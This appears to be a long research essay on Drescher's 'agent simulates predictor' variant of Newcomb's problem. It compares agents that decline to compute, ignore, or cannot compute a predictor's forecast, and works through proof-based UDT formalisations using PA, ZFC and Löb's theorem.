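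Simulation less clearly costs the agent $999,000 if the predictor is a player who wants only to forecast correctly. Two-boxing is the agent's best reply to either forecast, so simulating the predictor has no value to the agent by the measure Kovařík and colleagues use. In equilibrium, the agent two-boxes and the predictor leaves the large box empty, so standard game theory predicts that the agent gets $1,000 with or without simulation. Simulation makes the agent poorer only if it would otherwise have one-boxed, which it would do only if it treated its choice as evidence about the forecast, or as linked to the forecast in the way UDT proposes.

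The players' roles also differ. Kovařík and colleagues regard the ordinary Newcomb problem as a variant of their trust game, with the predictor in Alice's position and the agent in Bobble's. They note that the predictor in the Newcomb literature usually follows a fixed rule, whereas their results depend on both players acting strategically. In Drescher's problem, each side also anticipates the other. Only one player can do this in Kovařík and colleagues' model, unlike in work on program equilibrium, where the players' programs can read each other.

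Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the simulator always makes the best reply to what it learns. They acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply, and they would like to relax it in later work. The assumption matters a good deal for Drescher's problem because it rules out an agent that runs the simulation and one-boxes regardless.

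## Refusing to compute, ignoring the result, and being unable to compute

An agent that runs the simulation and one-boxes regardless knows the forecast, and it gets the million because it doesn't act on that knowledge. It is easily confused with an agent that could run the simulation but refuses to, or with one whose computer is too slow. All three one-box, and a predictor that understands them will fill the large box for each, but they rely on different abilities and fail in different circumstances.

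Let F be a logical fact, such as the forecast. An agent *declines to compute* F if it could derive F before it must choose but doesn't, because of how knowing F would affect its choice or other parties' predictions of that choice. Halpern and Pass's person who passes on a large number because testing it takes too long doesn't meet this definition, since they are only saving effort. An agent is *unable to compute* F if it cannot derive F in time. An agent *ignores* F if it derives F but would have chosen the same policy whatever F was. That policy may still mention F. For example, an agent that settles on "one-box if the forecast is 'one-box', otherwise two-box" uses the forecast only to carry out its policy, not to choose it.

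Two changes to the set-up distinguish these agents. If someone gives each of them a faster computer, the agent that was merely too slow now simulates the predictor and two-boxes, while the other two still one-box. If someone instead tells each of them the forecast, the agent that had declined to compute it now two-boxes, provided it updates on what it learns, while the agent that ignores the forecast still one-boxes.

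### No concept of "stop thinking"

In the 2010 discussion under cousin_it's post, ata proposed that the agent decline in this strict sense. Slepnev replied that UDT as then formalised had no concept of "stop thinking". UDT1.1 ranks mappings from inputs to outputs, and the thinking that goes into the ranking is not itself an output, so the theory never compares "think less" with other options. ata added in a follow-up that the agent can see through both boxes and has no concept of not wanting to see through them.

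Slepnev also explained why the agent finds no proof that one-boxing leads the predictor to expect one-boxing. A weak predictor can foresee a choice only if the reasoning behind it is short enough to follow. But while the agent searches for the proof, it doesn't know that it will use only a small fraction of its computing resources. The agent must therefore be able to count on stopping early while it is still reasoning. Slepnev thought a different implementation might fix this.

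Vanessa Kosoy later sketched an agent that can learn when not to compute something, in the discussion under Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). The agent plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a predictor that cooperates if it expects the agent to cooperate. Newcomb's problem has essentially the same structure, with one-boxing as cooperation. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's state and tries to simulate it. This works as long as the agent runs only programs that the predictor has enough computing power to run too. If the agent runs a more demanding program, the predictor may get the forecast wrong, and in Kosoy's example it then assumes that the agent will defect.

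Over many rounds, the agent can learn the hypothesis that if it runs no expensive programs and cooperates, the predictor will cooperate too. Acting on this hypothesis guarantees the agent the payoff of mutual cooperation. If the predictor cannot be exploited, no other hypothesis guarantees more, so the agent ends up cooperating without running the expensive programs. It may also learn exactly how the predictor's output depends on its own state, but that knowledge alone guarantees only the payoff of mutual defection, so it doesn't affect what the agent does.

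Kosoy's agent can decline to compute because Kosoy allows for hypotheses in which running a program affects the outside world. Slepnev's agent had no way to weigh such effects when deciding how long to reason. But Kosoy's solution depends on the agent learning from repeated experience. Drescher's agent faces the boxes only once, so it has to work out the same thing in advance.

### Generating a proof and using it

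In 2011 a commenter under Slepnev's post on Drescher's problem asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than some length N would earn it only $1,000. Another commenter agreed that the agent might prove this, but replied that the existing versions of UDT gave it no way to respond by not generating the long proof. This commenter thought the agent loses because it uses the long proof, not because it generates it. On this view, the agent could generate the long proof, ignore the result because of what it had proved about long proofs, and succeed. But UDT had no rules for deciding whether to ignore a result either.

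The questioner then suggested letting a proof take its own length as a premise. This would make the payoff the agent expects depend on the length of the proof it acts on, and the agent would choose a short proof worth $1,000,000. Slepnev replied that the theory in the formalisation did not do this.

The reply seems right about where Drescher's agent goes wrong. A forecast stored in memory does no harm unless the agent relies on it when comparing its options. To ignore it, the agent would have to go back to the probabilities it had before it learned the forecast, or to some substitute for them. The predictor's task is also harder than it looks, because it must convince itself that an agent that already knows the forecast won't use it.

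### Choosing the policy first

Both difficulties are smaller if the agent chooses its policy before it has the forecast. Someone replying to Martín Soto in 2024 described such an arrangement. Soto had argued that an agent cannot, by definition, have the full benefits of both updating and not updating. According to the reply, the agent may have the knowledge as long as that knowledge doesn't influence its choice of how to respond to it. Once the agent has chosen a policy, it can apply the policy to the forecast immediately, so it only has to delay updating.

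The reply adds that this turns Drescher's problem into Newcomb's problem with a transparent large box. The agent sees the box's contents before it acts, and its payoff depends on the policy it chose beforehand. Its options are now the four patterns of response to the forecast. Always one-boxing still earns the million, but the payoffs of the two patterns that vary with the forecast depend on how likely the predictor is to forecast "one-box" for each. Let x be that probability for an agent that does whatever the forecast says, and y the probability for an agent that does the opposite.

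Do what the forecast says: 1,000,000x + 1,000(1 − x)

Do the opposite: 1,001,000y

The first amount is at most a million, and the second exceeds a million only if y is above 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. A commenter who framed the problem this way guessed that x and y are both 0 on the usual reading, and concluded that the agent should one-box whatever the forecast.

Drescher's own transparent version, in *Good and Real*, determines both x and y by changing what the predictor forecasts. It predicts what the agent would do if it saw the million, and fills the box if it predicts one-boxing. An agent that does what the forecast says would one-box on seeing the million, so x is 1. An agent that does the opposite would take both boxes, so y is 0, and it finds an empty box and takes only that. The predictor doesn't need to know what the agent does with an empty box.

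In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Abram Demski defended a similar arrangement against Kosoy. If an agent spends all its time calculating and chooses only at the end, a slower predictor can't predict the choice. Demski argued that the agent could instead choose early, where the predictor can see it, and keep refining its probabilities afterwards. He admitted that the agent might realise too late that choosing early would have been better, and that it should then probably two-box. Kosoy doubted that the problem makes sense at all, since an agent with far more computing power than the predictor could work out the prediction and do the opposite, which undermines the assumption that the predictor gets the first round right. Demski answered that the agent could do this but has no particular motive to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. The figures above support Demski, because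 doing the opposite is worthwhile only against a predictor that almost always mistakes such an agent for a one-boxer.

### The same boxes for each agent

The table uses Drescher's original payoffs and a predictor that studies the agent's program without running it. The predictor fills the large box only if it can establish that the agent will one-box when the box is full. The last row shows Drescher's agent for comparison.

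| Agent | What the predictor must verify to fill the box | What the agent knows when it acts | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is unable to compute the forecast | It one-boxes when it hasn't worked out the forecast, and it is too slow to do so | The rules of the problem | $1,000,000 |
| Declines to compute it | It one-boxes when it hasn't worked out the forecast, and it won't do so before choosing | The rules of the problem | $1,000,000 |
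| Computes it but ignores it in choosing a policy | Its policy is to one-box when the forecast is "one-box", and it will keep to that policy | The rules and the forecast | $1,000,000 |
| Computes it and makes the best reply | Nothing it could verify would justify filling the box | The rules and the forecast | $1,000 |

The slow agent is probably the easiest to check, because its speed limit is a simple fact about its hardware, though the predictor must still rule out shortcuts that would reveal the forecast without a full simulation. For the agent that declines, the predictor must show that nothing the program does, over what may be a long run, amounts to working out the forecast. Following the run step by step is unlikely to be practical. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* explains that the obvious way to prove what a program does involves writing out its memory, which takes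 more symbols the longer the program has run. The predictor therefore has to be able to tell from the program's design that it will refuse.

If the agent chooses its policy first, the predictor can follow the short opening stage, confirm that the program will apply the policy chosen there, and skip the rest. The person who replied to Soto said this is why a powerful agent would want to start by reasoning like a small one, so that others can follow its reasoning. An agent that computes the forecast and then ignores it gets the same million only if the predictor can see that the forecast doesn't influence the agent's later choice.

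Knowing the forecast can even earn an agent a little more money. Suppose the predictor uses Drescher's transparent rule and is right 99% of the time. An agent that declines to compute the forecast and one-boxes gets the million in 99% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of $990,000. An agent that computes the forecast and acts as predicted also gets the million in 99% of cases, but takes the $1,000 when the box is wrongly left empty, so it averages $990,010. Soto is right that this agent can't get the full benefit of the information, since it must leave the $1,000 behind whenever the box is full. But it can use the information when the box is empty without putting the million at risk.

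### Whether ignorance does any work

An agent can get the million without being ignorant of the forecast. The agent that chose its policy first knows the forecast as well as Drescher's agent does, and earns as much as the agent that refused to look. It also does well when it can't refuse to look. If the large box is transparent from the start, an agent that one-boxes only when it hasn't seen the contents will take both boxes, so a predictor that knows this will leave the large box empty.

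An agent can also find the box empty without knowing anything about the forecast. Suppose a predictor like Kosoy's has to run the agent's program to forecast its choice, and predicts two-boxing if it can't finish. Instead of simulating the predictor, the agent spends the same amount of time calculating digits of pi, and then one-boxes. Its program is just as hard for the predictor to run, so the box is empty. An agent that simulates the predictor and ignores the result has the same problem, unless the predictor can tell from the early part of the program what the agent will do. Declining to compute does better here than ignoring the result, but only because it makes the program quicker to run.

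The reply to Soto distinguishes two ways in which an agent can lose the cooperation of others because of what it knows. The agent may stop following the policy it shares with its less informed self, so that its actions no longer depend on that policy, as happens with Drescher's agent. Or its actions may still depend on the policy, but in a way too complicated for the other party to see, as happens with the agent calculating digits of pi. Choosing a policy early and keeping to it avoids the first problem. It also avoids the second if the predictor can separately inspect the stage at which the agent chooses the policy.

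So the forecast must not influence the agent's choice of policy, and the predictor must be able to tell that it doesn't. Choosing the policy before computing the forecast is a convenient way to meet both conditions. An agent that can't keep to a policy once it knows more can refuse to compute the forecast instead. This includes any agent that updates on everything it calculates. Even without computing the forecast, such an agent can be nearly certain that the box is full once it has settled on one-boxing, because it trusts the predictor. Unlike a computed forecast, this confidence does no harm as long as the agent remembers that it would expect an empty box if it were going to take both.

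## Whether an agent can decide not to deduce an easy fact

An agent that refuses to work out the forecast has to decide on the refusal before it knows the forecast. With a long calculation this seems unproblematic, since anyone can decide not to factorise a 300-digit number without having any idea of its factors. But Drescher's agent can simulate the predictor with ease, and the easier a deduction is, the harder it is to see how an agent could consider it and then decide against it. The case against such a decision has four premises:

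1. To judge that a deduction would do harm, an agent must reason about what it would find. If the fact is easy, this reasoning may already reveal it.
2. An agent that is sure it will one-box, and sure that the predictor is reliable, can infer that the large box is full without simulating anything.
3. Deciding whether to think about something is itself thinking, so the agent would first have to decide whether to do that, and so on without end.
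4. An agent makes some deductions whether it wants to or not.

Any one of these could be enough to defeat the refusal.

### Knowing the harm without knowing the answer

Sometimes an agent can't tell whether a deduction would hurt without making it. Suppose the agent would make a bad choice if it learned that a certain number is prime, and a good one if it learned that the number is composite. To be sure whether testing the number would hurt, the agent has to test it. If the number is large, the agent could instead rely on an estimate of how common primes of that size are, but it can't do this with 7, because it knows that 7 is prime as soon as it understands the question.

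Drescher's problem is different because both answers lead to the same choice. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more under either forecast, and the agent can see this without running any of the predictor's program. Wei Dai, writing as the predictor in the discussion under cousin_it's post, says that the agent will prefer two-boxing "no matter what my prediction actually is". Knowing that two-boxing pays more under every possible forecast doesn't reveal the actual one, just as knowing that any number times zero is zero doesn't reveal the number.

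The agent needs a further step, because for either forecast, the informed agent does $1,000 better. Being informed hurts the agent because the predictor anticipates how the informed agent will respond. So the agent must also work out that the forecast will be "two-box" if it simulates, and "one-box" if it one-boxes without simulating. This comes close to deducing the forecast, but the agent can't infer the forecast from these two conditionals while it hasn't decided whether to simulate.

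An agent that knows it will inevitably simulate the predictor, as in the version Dai described, can conclude that the large box is empty before running the simulation. The objection is correct about this agent, but this agent could never choose whether to simulate. When simulating is optional, the agent can work out that simulating would hurt it without knowing what the predictor has forecast.

### What an agent can infer from its own choice

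Matters change once the agent has decided to one-box without simulating. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent gives probability p to its own one-boxing, then its probability that the large box is full is

P(full) = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p.

An undecided agent, with p at 0.5, thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty. When p reaches 0.999, the probability that the box is full is 98.9%. An agent that knows what it intends to do can therefore be ignorant of the forecast only while it is undecided.

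One way to block the inference is to deny that a deliberating agent should have a value for p. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that someone choosing between options should not assign them probabilities. Suppose an agent prefers option a to option b, and someone offers it a ticket that pays $1 if it chooses a. The agent can buy the ticket and then choose a, so it should be willing to pay anything up to $1. If betting rates measure belief, the agent is already certain that it will choose a. It then no longer regards b as a serious possibility, so principles of rational choice have no options left to rule out. Levi claims only that such probabilities are useless in deliberation, not that they are contradictory.

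If p has no value, P(full) has none either. Hájek uses this kind of consequence as an objection to Levi's view in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. His example is a man deciding between holidays in Italy and Iraq, who believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On Levi's view, the man can't assign a probability to her worrying. The same consequence would be convenient for an agent that wants to stay ignorant of the forecast. The agent could still compare its options, because evidential theory needs only the probability of a full box given each choice, and Levi's ban covers unconditional probabilities. Levi's view would also give the agent a reason not to simulate, because an agent that learned an infallible predictor's forecast and went on trusting it would know its own choice and have nothing left to decide.

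Resting the refusal on Levi's thesis would be risky, though, because philosophers disagree sharply about it. Liu and Price, who defend it, report that some writers treat it as almost a platitude and others as clearly false. Hájek replies to Levi that an agent may be sure it will choose rationally and still need time to find out which option is rational. He adds that a diner who is certain of choosing the red wine can still choose the white. Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), agrees with Hájek that some arguments for the thesis fail but thinks he overlooks its most plausible version.

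Suppose the agent assigns itself a 99.9% probability of one-boxing and so is 98.9% sure that the box is full. It still prefers to one-box, because the probability of a full box given that it two-boxes is still 1%, which makes two-boxing worth $11,000 and one-boxing $990,000. The agent expects a full box because it expects to one-box, so it drops that expectation when it supposes that it will two-box. A forecast obtained by simulation would stay the same whichever choice the agent supposed it would make.

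### When self-knowledge removes the link

This answer assumes that the agent's choice is still evidence about the box once the agent knows its own beliefs and desires. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey denied this in the 1980s. Huttegger (2023) reconstructs their argument in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Some factor in the agent must allow the predictor to foresee its choice, and in a rational agent that factor can influence the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires therefore already has any information its choice could give it about the box. The probability that the box is full is then the same for either choice, so the agent should take both boxes. David Lewis accepted that if full rationality includes self-knowledge, a fully rational agent couldn't face a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory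 should guide partly rational agents too.

With the usual payoffs, an evidential agent prefers one box as long as P(full | one-box) exceeds P(full | two-box) by more than 0.001, since a difference of 0.001 in the chance of a million dollars is worth $1,000. Brian Skyrms modelled an agent that keeps shifting probability towards whichever option looks better. In his model, the gap between the two conditional probabilities shrinks to zero as the agent becomes sure of either choice. An undecided agent first moves towards one-boxing, then stops when the gap has narrowed to 0.001, because the options then look equally good.

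The agent can get stuck very close to certainty. Suppose the gap is 3.92x(1 − x), where x is the agent's probability of two-boxing, so that the gap is 0.98 when x is one half. The agent then gets stuck when x is about 0.00026, or one chance in 3,900. Skyrms describes such an agent as almost sure about taking one box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

Huttegger thinks the agent has no good reason to stop there. As long as its choice still carries some information about the box, it may have more to learn about itself. In his model the gap therefore keeps shrinking even when the options look equally good, and an agent that at first headed towards one-boxing ends up certain that it will two-box. He allows an exception for an agent that believes the predictor knows more than it does about how it decides, since the gap may then stay wide enough for it to one-box. Huttegger considers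 this an uncomfortable position, because such an agent believes that something other than its beliefs, its desires and its standard of choice affects what it does.

Drescher's agent doesn't fit the exception well. Its predictor works from a high-level understanding of the agent's theory and computing power, and the agent can know both about itself. So if Huttegger is right, an evidential agent with this much self-knowledge will take both boxes even if it never runs the predictor. The predictor will foresee this and leave the large box empty. The agent might qualify if it also avoided examining its own program, but then it would have to avoid much more than running the predictor.

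A UDT agent has a better defence, because it considers what would follow if its algorithm returned a different output, rather than what its choice is evidence of. Knowing its own beliefs and desires gives it no reason to hold the forecast fixed. It can therefore infer from its own one-boxing that the box is full and still expect that the box would be empty if it two-boxed. This fails only if the predictor reached its forecast in a way that doesn't depend on the agent's algorithm, since the forecast then wouldn't change with the algorithm's output.

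The inference requires the agent to trust the predictor. A commenter on *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* points out that in two formal versions of Drescher's problem, the agent's proof system can't prove that the predictor's is consistent. One could argue that such an agent is right to two-box, because it has no assurance that the predictor reasons correctly and so can't safely infer "the box is full" from "I will one-box".

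### Deciding whether to think

If the agent has to deliberate about whether to simulate, it seems that it should first deliberate about whether that deliberation is worthwhile, and so on. Computer programs routinely deal with this kind of regress. A chess program, for example, decides whether to examine another line of play or make its move by applying a short rule, such as continuing as long as the expected improvement in its move is worth more than the time. It doesn't analyse this choice as thoroughly as it analyses the position, and it applies the rule without first computing whether to do so, which ends the regress.

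Philosophical models of deliberation do much the same. Skyrms's agent adjusts its probabilities by a fixed law and stops when its options look equally good. Brad Armendt, as Huttegger reports, lets a rational agent stop deliberating when costs or other constraints force it to. Eells gives his agent a sense of urgency, so it avoids staying undecided as the time to act approaches. Huttegger objects that this adds attitudes that evidential theory doesn't contain and so creates a new decision theory. A rule against simulating is open to the same objection. If a designer adds it by hand for this one problem, the result isn't the general theory that Slepnev asked for.

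The chess program's rule would also give the wrong answer here. It has the same flaw as Good's formula in Newcomb Revelation, since it uses the probability that the box is full for an agent that doesn't simulate. An agent that plans to one-box would therefore value the simulation at $1,000 and run it at any lower price, and a predictor that knows this would expect it to take both boxes. A better rule would have to account for how an agent's disposition to run a calculation affects the prediction.

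A simple alternative is a flat ban on running any program that would reveal a forecast of the agent's choice before it has chosen. The predictor can easily check that the agent follows it, and the agent can apply it without much thought. The ban costs the agent $1,000 whenever the supposed predictor is really Nesov's two-boxing rock. Suppose the agent gives probability r to facing such a rock and otherwise faces a predictor that never errs. Under the ban it expects (1 − r) × $1,000,000. An agent that simulates and makes the best reply gets $1,000 whichever it faces, so the ban is better unless r is above 99.9%. A wider ban on calculating anything about other agents would do much more harm, since it would also stop Alice from testing the assistant that would manage her savings.

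The agent could instead stop reasoning after a set time, whatever the subject. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. *Predictable Exploration* considers an agent that gets its beliefs from a logical inductor, and concludes that running the inductor for less time may make the agent more predictable but also makes it less intelligent. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski asks for a principled way to avoid the chaos of stopping too early without running so long that the agent deduces facts it would do better to ignore. In a comment, Richard Ngo asks why not simply run the inductor to a specified stage first. That would end the regress, but the designer would have to choose the stage without knowing exactly what the agent will have deduced by then. A prover with limited time faces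 a similar difficulty.

### Deductions that happen anyway

A person who glances at "6 + 1" knows the answer before deciding whether to work it out. Philosophers generally deny that people can believe something, or stop believing it, just by deciding to. Even a large reward probably wouldn't get anyone to sincerely believe that 6 + 1 is 8. People can usually control whether they look at something or start a calculation. They can therefore refuse to do a long division, but they can't help noticing an obvious consequence of what is already in view.

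Ordinary probability theory assumes that agents are logically omniscient, which leaves even less room for refusal. Hájek quotes Robert Stalnaker's remark that computation is "unintelligible as an activity of a deductively omniscient agent". Such an agent has already made every deduction, so it never has the chance to decline one. A commenter under Slepnev's *Example decision theory problem* similarly argues that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, can "fairly trivially" work out whether the large box is full, so it will take both boxes. The commenter adds that the predictor can easily foresee this. AIXI therefore ends up with $1,000 even in the ordinary Newcomb problem.

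Hájek uses Stalnaker's remark against Levi. If a rational agent saw at once which options were best, it wouldn't deliberate. Anyone who thinks that rational agents deliberate must therefore allow that they take time to reach conclusions, and an agent that takes time can leave some conclusions unreached. Levi holds that we justify a change of belief as we justify a choice, by showing that it serves the goals of the inquiry at least as well as the alternatives. On this view, an agent could be justified in refusing to deduce the forecast, provided that its goals include getting the million as well as learning the truth about the forecast.

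A program has more control over what it deduces than a person who glances at a sum. It simulates its predictor only if it contains an instruction to load and run the predictor's code. But even without a simulation, a general theorem prover could derive the forecast while working on a different question, or the program could have stored the result from an earlier run. Hájek notes that one can have a degree of belief without attending to it, and Huttegger allows that a deliberator may process its beliefs about itself unconsciously. So an agent that never calls the simulator may still have the forecast among the beliefs it acts on. A designer can inspect a simple enough program for such routes, but a person has no comparable way to check their own mind.

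### When the refusal is coherent

An agent can coherently refuse to derive a fact if the derivation is a separate step it can skip, and if it can tell, without deriving the fact, that deriving it would leave the agent worse off. It must judge this by a limited procedure that it applies without first deliberating about whether to apply it. In Drescher's problem, a UDT program can meet these conditions if its designer has made the simulator optional and given the program a suitable rule.

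An evidential agent that knows itself as well as Huttegger's does could coherently make the same refusal, but it would gain nothing, because it would take both boxes anyway. A logically omniscient agent could not refuse at all. Even the UDT program must apply its rule again each time it could call the simulator before choosing, since a single later call would undo the refusal.

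## Proof-searching agents with more power than the predictor

A designer can stop some programs from working out a forecast by making the simulator optional, but a proof-based agent has no separate simulator to leave out. It chooses by searching for mathematical proofs of what each action would yield, and a long enough search will also find a proof of what the predictor's program returns. Vladimir Slepnev and others used such agents to turn Drescher's story into theorems that specify what the agent and the predictor must each be able to prove for the agent to end up with $1,000.

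### How a proof-based agent chooses

A deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, an accurate enough description of that world gives every other action probability zero, and evidential theory can't say what would follow from an event of probability zero. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, uses proofs instead. The world is a program U that returns a payoff, and the agent is a program A that U calls while it runs. The agent has the source code of both. If A() = 1 stands for one-boxing and A() = 2 for two-boxing, the ordinary Newcomb problem looks like this:

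```
small box = 1,000
large box = 1,000,000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
U() = large box if A() = 1, otherwise small box + large box
```

U calls A once for the prediction and again for the choice, so the predictor is always right.

The agent searches all proofs up to a maximum length for theorems of the form "if A() = a then U() = u", then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Here it can easily prove "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000", so it one-boxes. Both theorems follow from the code of U alone, regardless of how A works internally.

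One of these two theorems always has a false premise, since the agent takes only one of the actions. In logic, a conditional with a false premise is true whatever it concludes, so "If A() = 2 then U() = 1,000,000,000" is true of an agent that one-boxes. Slepnev argues that such statements don't mislead the agent, because it makes the premise of the winning theorem true by acting on it. If it had proved that two-boxing yields a billion dollars, it would have two-boxed and received $1,000, so its axioms would have proved something false. As long as the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only truths, the agent gets the payoff stated in the theorem it acted on.

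This argument doesn't rule out that the agent underestimates the action it rejects. Suppose the agent stops searching after proving "if A() = 1 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000". It two-boxes, so the premise A() = 1 is false, which makes the first theorem true but misleading. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2014) discusses this as the problem of spurious counterfactuals.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) constructs such a case. The world pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. Another program gives the agent a proof, and if the proof is valid and shows some action to be best, the agent takes that action. The other program searches for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that any other action yields at most 5. If such a proof exists, the agent receives it and takes action 1. The claim about other actions is then true because the agent never takes them. The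 whole claim is therefore true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true" can prove the claim itself. So the proof exists, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev presents a remedy worked out with Vladimir Nesov. The agent uses a halting oracle to find out whether a statement has a proof of any length. Before comparing payoffs, it checks whether its axioms prove that it won't take some action, and if they do, it takes that action at once. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe. If the axioms are sound, they therefore can't prove that the agent won't take a given action. They also can't prove two different payoffs for one action, because that would imply that the agent doesn't take that action. In Newcomb's problem, only the two intended theorems remain,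 and the agent one-boxes.

An agent without an oracle can apply the same test for a limited number of steps (Nesov 2012, *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*), but its designer must know how long the intended proofs are. Neither version solves Drescher's problem. A comment under Slepnev's post says that the theory has a good account of "fair" problems but none of "even slightly 'unfair' problems", and gives "agent simulates predictor" as an example.

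### Slepnev's version with two proof limits

A prover can be powerful because it has strong axioms or because it can search through long proofs. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, covering addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Since numbers can encode programs, PA can also prove things about what programs do. If a program stops, PA can prove what it returns by writing out its run step by step. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove that its own axioms are consistent (free of contradictions) unless they are inconsistent.

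ZFC is the set theory mathematicians usually take as the foundation of their subject. It proves everything PA proves about numbers, and also proves that PA is sound. Like PA, ZFC can't prove its own consistency, and PA can't prove ZFC's consistency either.

In Drescher's problem, the predictor's high-level understanding corresponds to strong axioms, and the agent's ability to simulate the predictor corresponds to a long search. Slepnev's 2011 formalisation gives the predictor the stronger axioms and the agent the longer search. The agent generates all proofs up to length M and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. The predictor generates only proofs up to a much smaller length N, but has an extra axiom stating that the agent's proof system is consistent. If the predictor proves what the agent will do, it fills or empties the large box accordingly.

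The predictor can't follow the agent's whole search. It can, however, reason about the outcome:

1. The agent can search far enough to write out the predictor's run, so it will prove that the large box contains some amount X.
2. It will therefore prove that one-boxing yields X and that two-boxing yields X + $1,000.
3. If it one-boxed, it would have to have found another proof, showing that one-boxing yields at least X + $1,000.
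4. With A() = 1 true, the two theorems about one-boxing would give U() two different values, so the agent's proof system would be inconsistent.
5. The extra axiom rules this out, so the agent two-boxes.

As in Drescher's informal version, the argument works whether X is zero or a million, so the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

The original statement didn't specify what the predictor does if it proves nothing either way. A commenter suggested a predictor that looks only for a proof of one-boxing and fills the box if it finds one. According to the reply, the agent would still two-box for the same reason, unless it also searched for only one kind of proof.

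### The lemma behind the 2015 cases

In 2015 a forum contributor writing as orthonormal gave two related cases, one where the agent succeeds and one where it fails. In both, one side uses ZFC but considers only proofs up to length N, while the other uses PA and can consider proofs of any length. The same lemma explains both results.

Let A() be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a short proof that A() stops within some number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of this statement:

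A() = 1 if and only if PA proves that A() = 1.

"Short" here means the proof's length grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, or about as fast as the number of digits in that number.

ZFC proves that A() = 1 if and only if PA proves that A() = 1. If PA proves that A() = 1, then A() = 1, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. If A() = 1, then PA proves it, because the program stops after finitely many steps and its run can be written out as a proof in PA.

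The proof in ZFC only has to show that the run could be written out in PA, which takes far fewer symbols than writing it out. The PA proof may be enormous, and its length can grow with the square of the number of steps. This doesn't affect the lemma, because the side that uses PA has no limit on proof length.

### An agent that trusts the predictor

In the case where the agent succeeds, the predictor searches through all proofs in PA until it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes. It then fills the large box if the agent one-boxes and empties it if the agent two-boxes. The agent searches proofs in ZFC up to length N. It looks first for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then for $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, and takes the action named in the first proof it finds. If it finds none, it two-boxes.

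The agent's search is finite, so the lemma applies to it. ZFC can prove that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does, and that the predictor fills the box under the same condition. If N is large enough, the agent can therefore prove "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000".

The agent must not find a better-looking proof before these. If it found a proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, it would two-box immediately, and ZFC could prove that it did. ZFC would then prove both U() = 1,001,000 and U() = 1,000, so no such proof exists if ZFC is consistent. The same argument rules out proofs that one-boxing yields $1,001,000 or that two-boxing yields $1,000,000. On its second pass, the agent therefore finds the proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and it one-boxes. Writing out the agent's run gives a PA proof that it one-boxes, so the predictor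 finds a proof and fills the box.

Before choosing, this agent proves only that the forecast will match its choice, not what the forecast is. It can prove this because its axioms imply that PA, and therefore the predictor, proves nothing false. It is in much the same position as the weaker agent in Drescher's story, which one-boxes because it expects the predictor to understand it.

### An agent that simulates the predictor

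Now the two sides exchange proof systems and search limits. The predictor searches proofs in ZFC up to length N, and empties the box if it finds no proof. The agent searches all proofs in PA, trying the payoffs in the same order as before. The agent needs a halting oracle to determine when to move on to the next payoff, because an unsuccessful search through infinitely many proofs would never end.

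The predictor's search is now the finite one, so the lemma applies to the predictor. ZFC can prove that the forecast is "one-box" exactly when PA proves that it is. The predictor can then consider each possible forecast in turn.

Suppose the forecast is "one-box". PA proves this, so it also proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, which is the first payoff the agent looks for. PA can't also prove that one-boxing yields $1,001,000, because the agent might act on that proof and receive only $1,000,000, contradicting PA's soundness. So the agent two-boxes.

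If the forecast is "two-box", PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,000. It proves no higher payoff for either action, because the agent would act on such a proof and fail to get the money. It also can't prove that one-boxing yields $1,000, since the box is empty. The agent reaches its third pass and two-boxes again.

ZFC has short proofs of all these steps. The predictor therefore proves that the agent two-boxes, and leaves the box empty.

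| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's proof search | ZFC, up to length N | PA, any length |
| Predictor's proof search | PA, any length | ZFC, up to length N |
| What the agent's axioms prove about one-boxing | It yields $1,000,000 | It yields $0 |
| What the agent's axioms prove about two-boxing | It yields $1,000 | It yields $1,000 |
| Agent's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

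The agent on the right of the table searches longer and also lacks the axioms that would allow it to trust the predictor, so the comparison doesn't show which of these two differences costs it $999,000.

### A version without length limits

In a follow-up post, orthonormal described an infinite version based on an idea from Jessica Taylor. It replaces proofs of unlimited length in PA with proofs in a stronger system, PA+Π1. This system adds to PA every true statement of the form "every whole number has property P", where a finite calculation can check P for any given number. One such statement is that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. No ordinary program can list all these truths, but a program with a halting oracle can test any one of them, because the oracle can determine whether a search for a counterexample would ever stop.

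The side with ZFC now has an ordinary halting oracle and no limit on proof length. The side with PA+Π1 has a second-level oracle, which determines whether programs that use a halting oracle will stop, so this side can still work out everything the ZFC side does.

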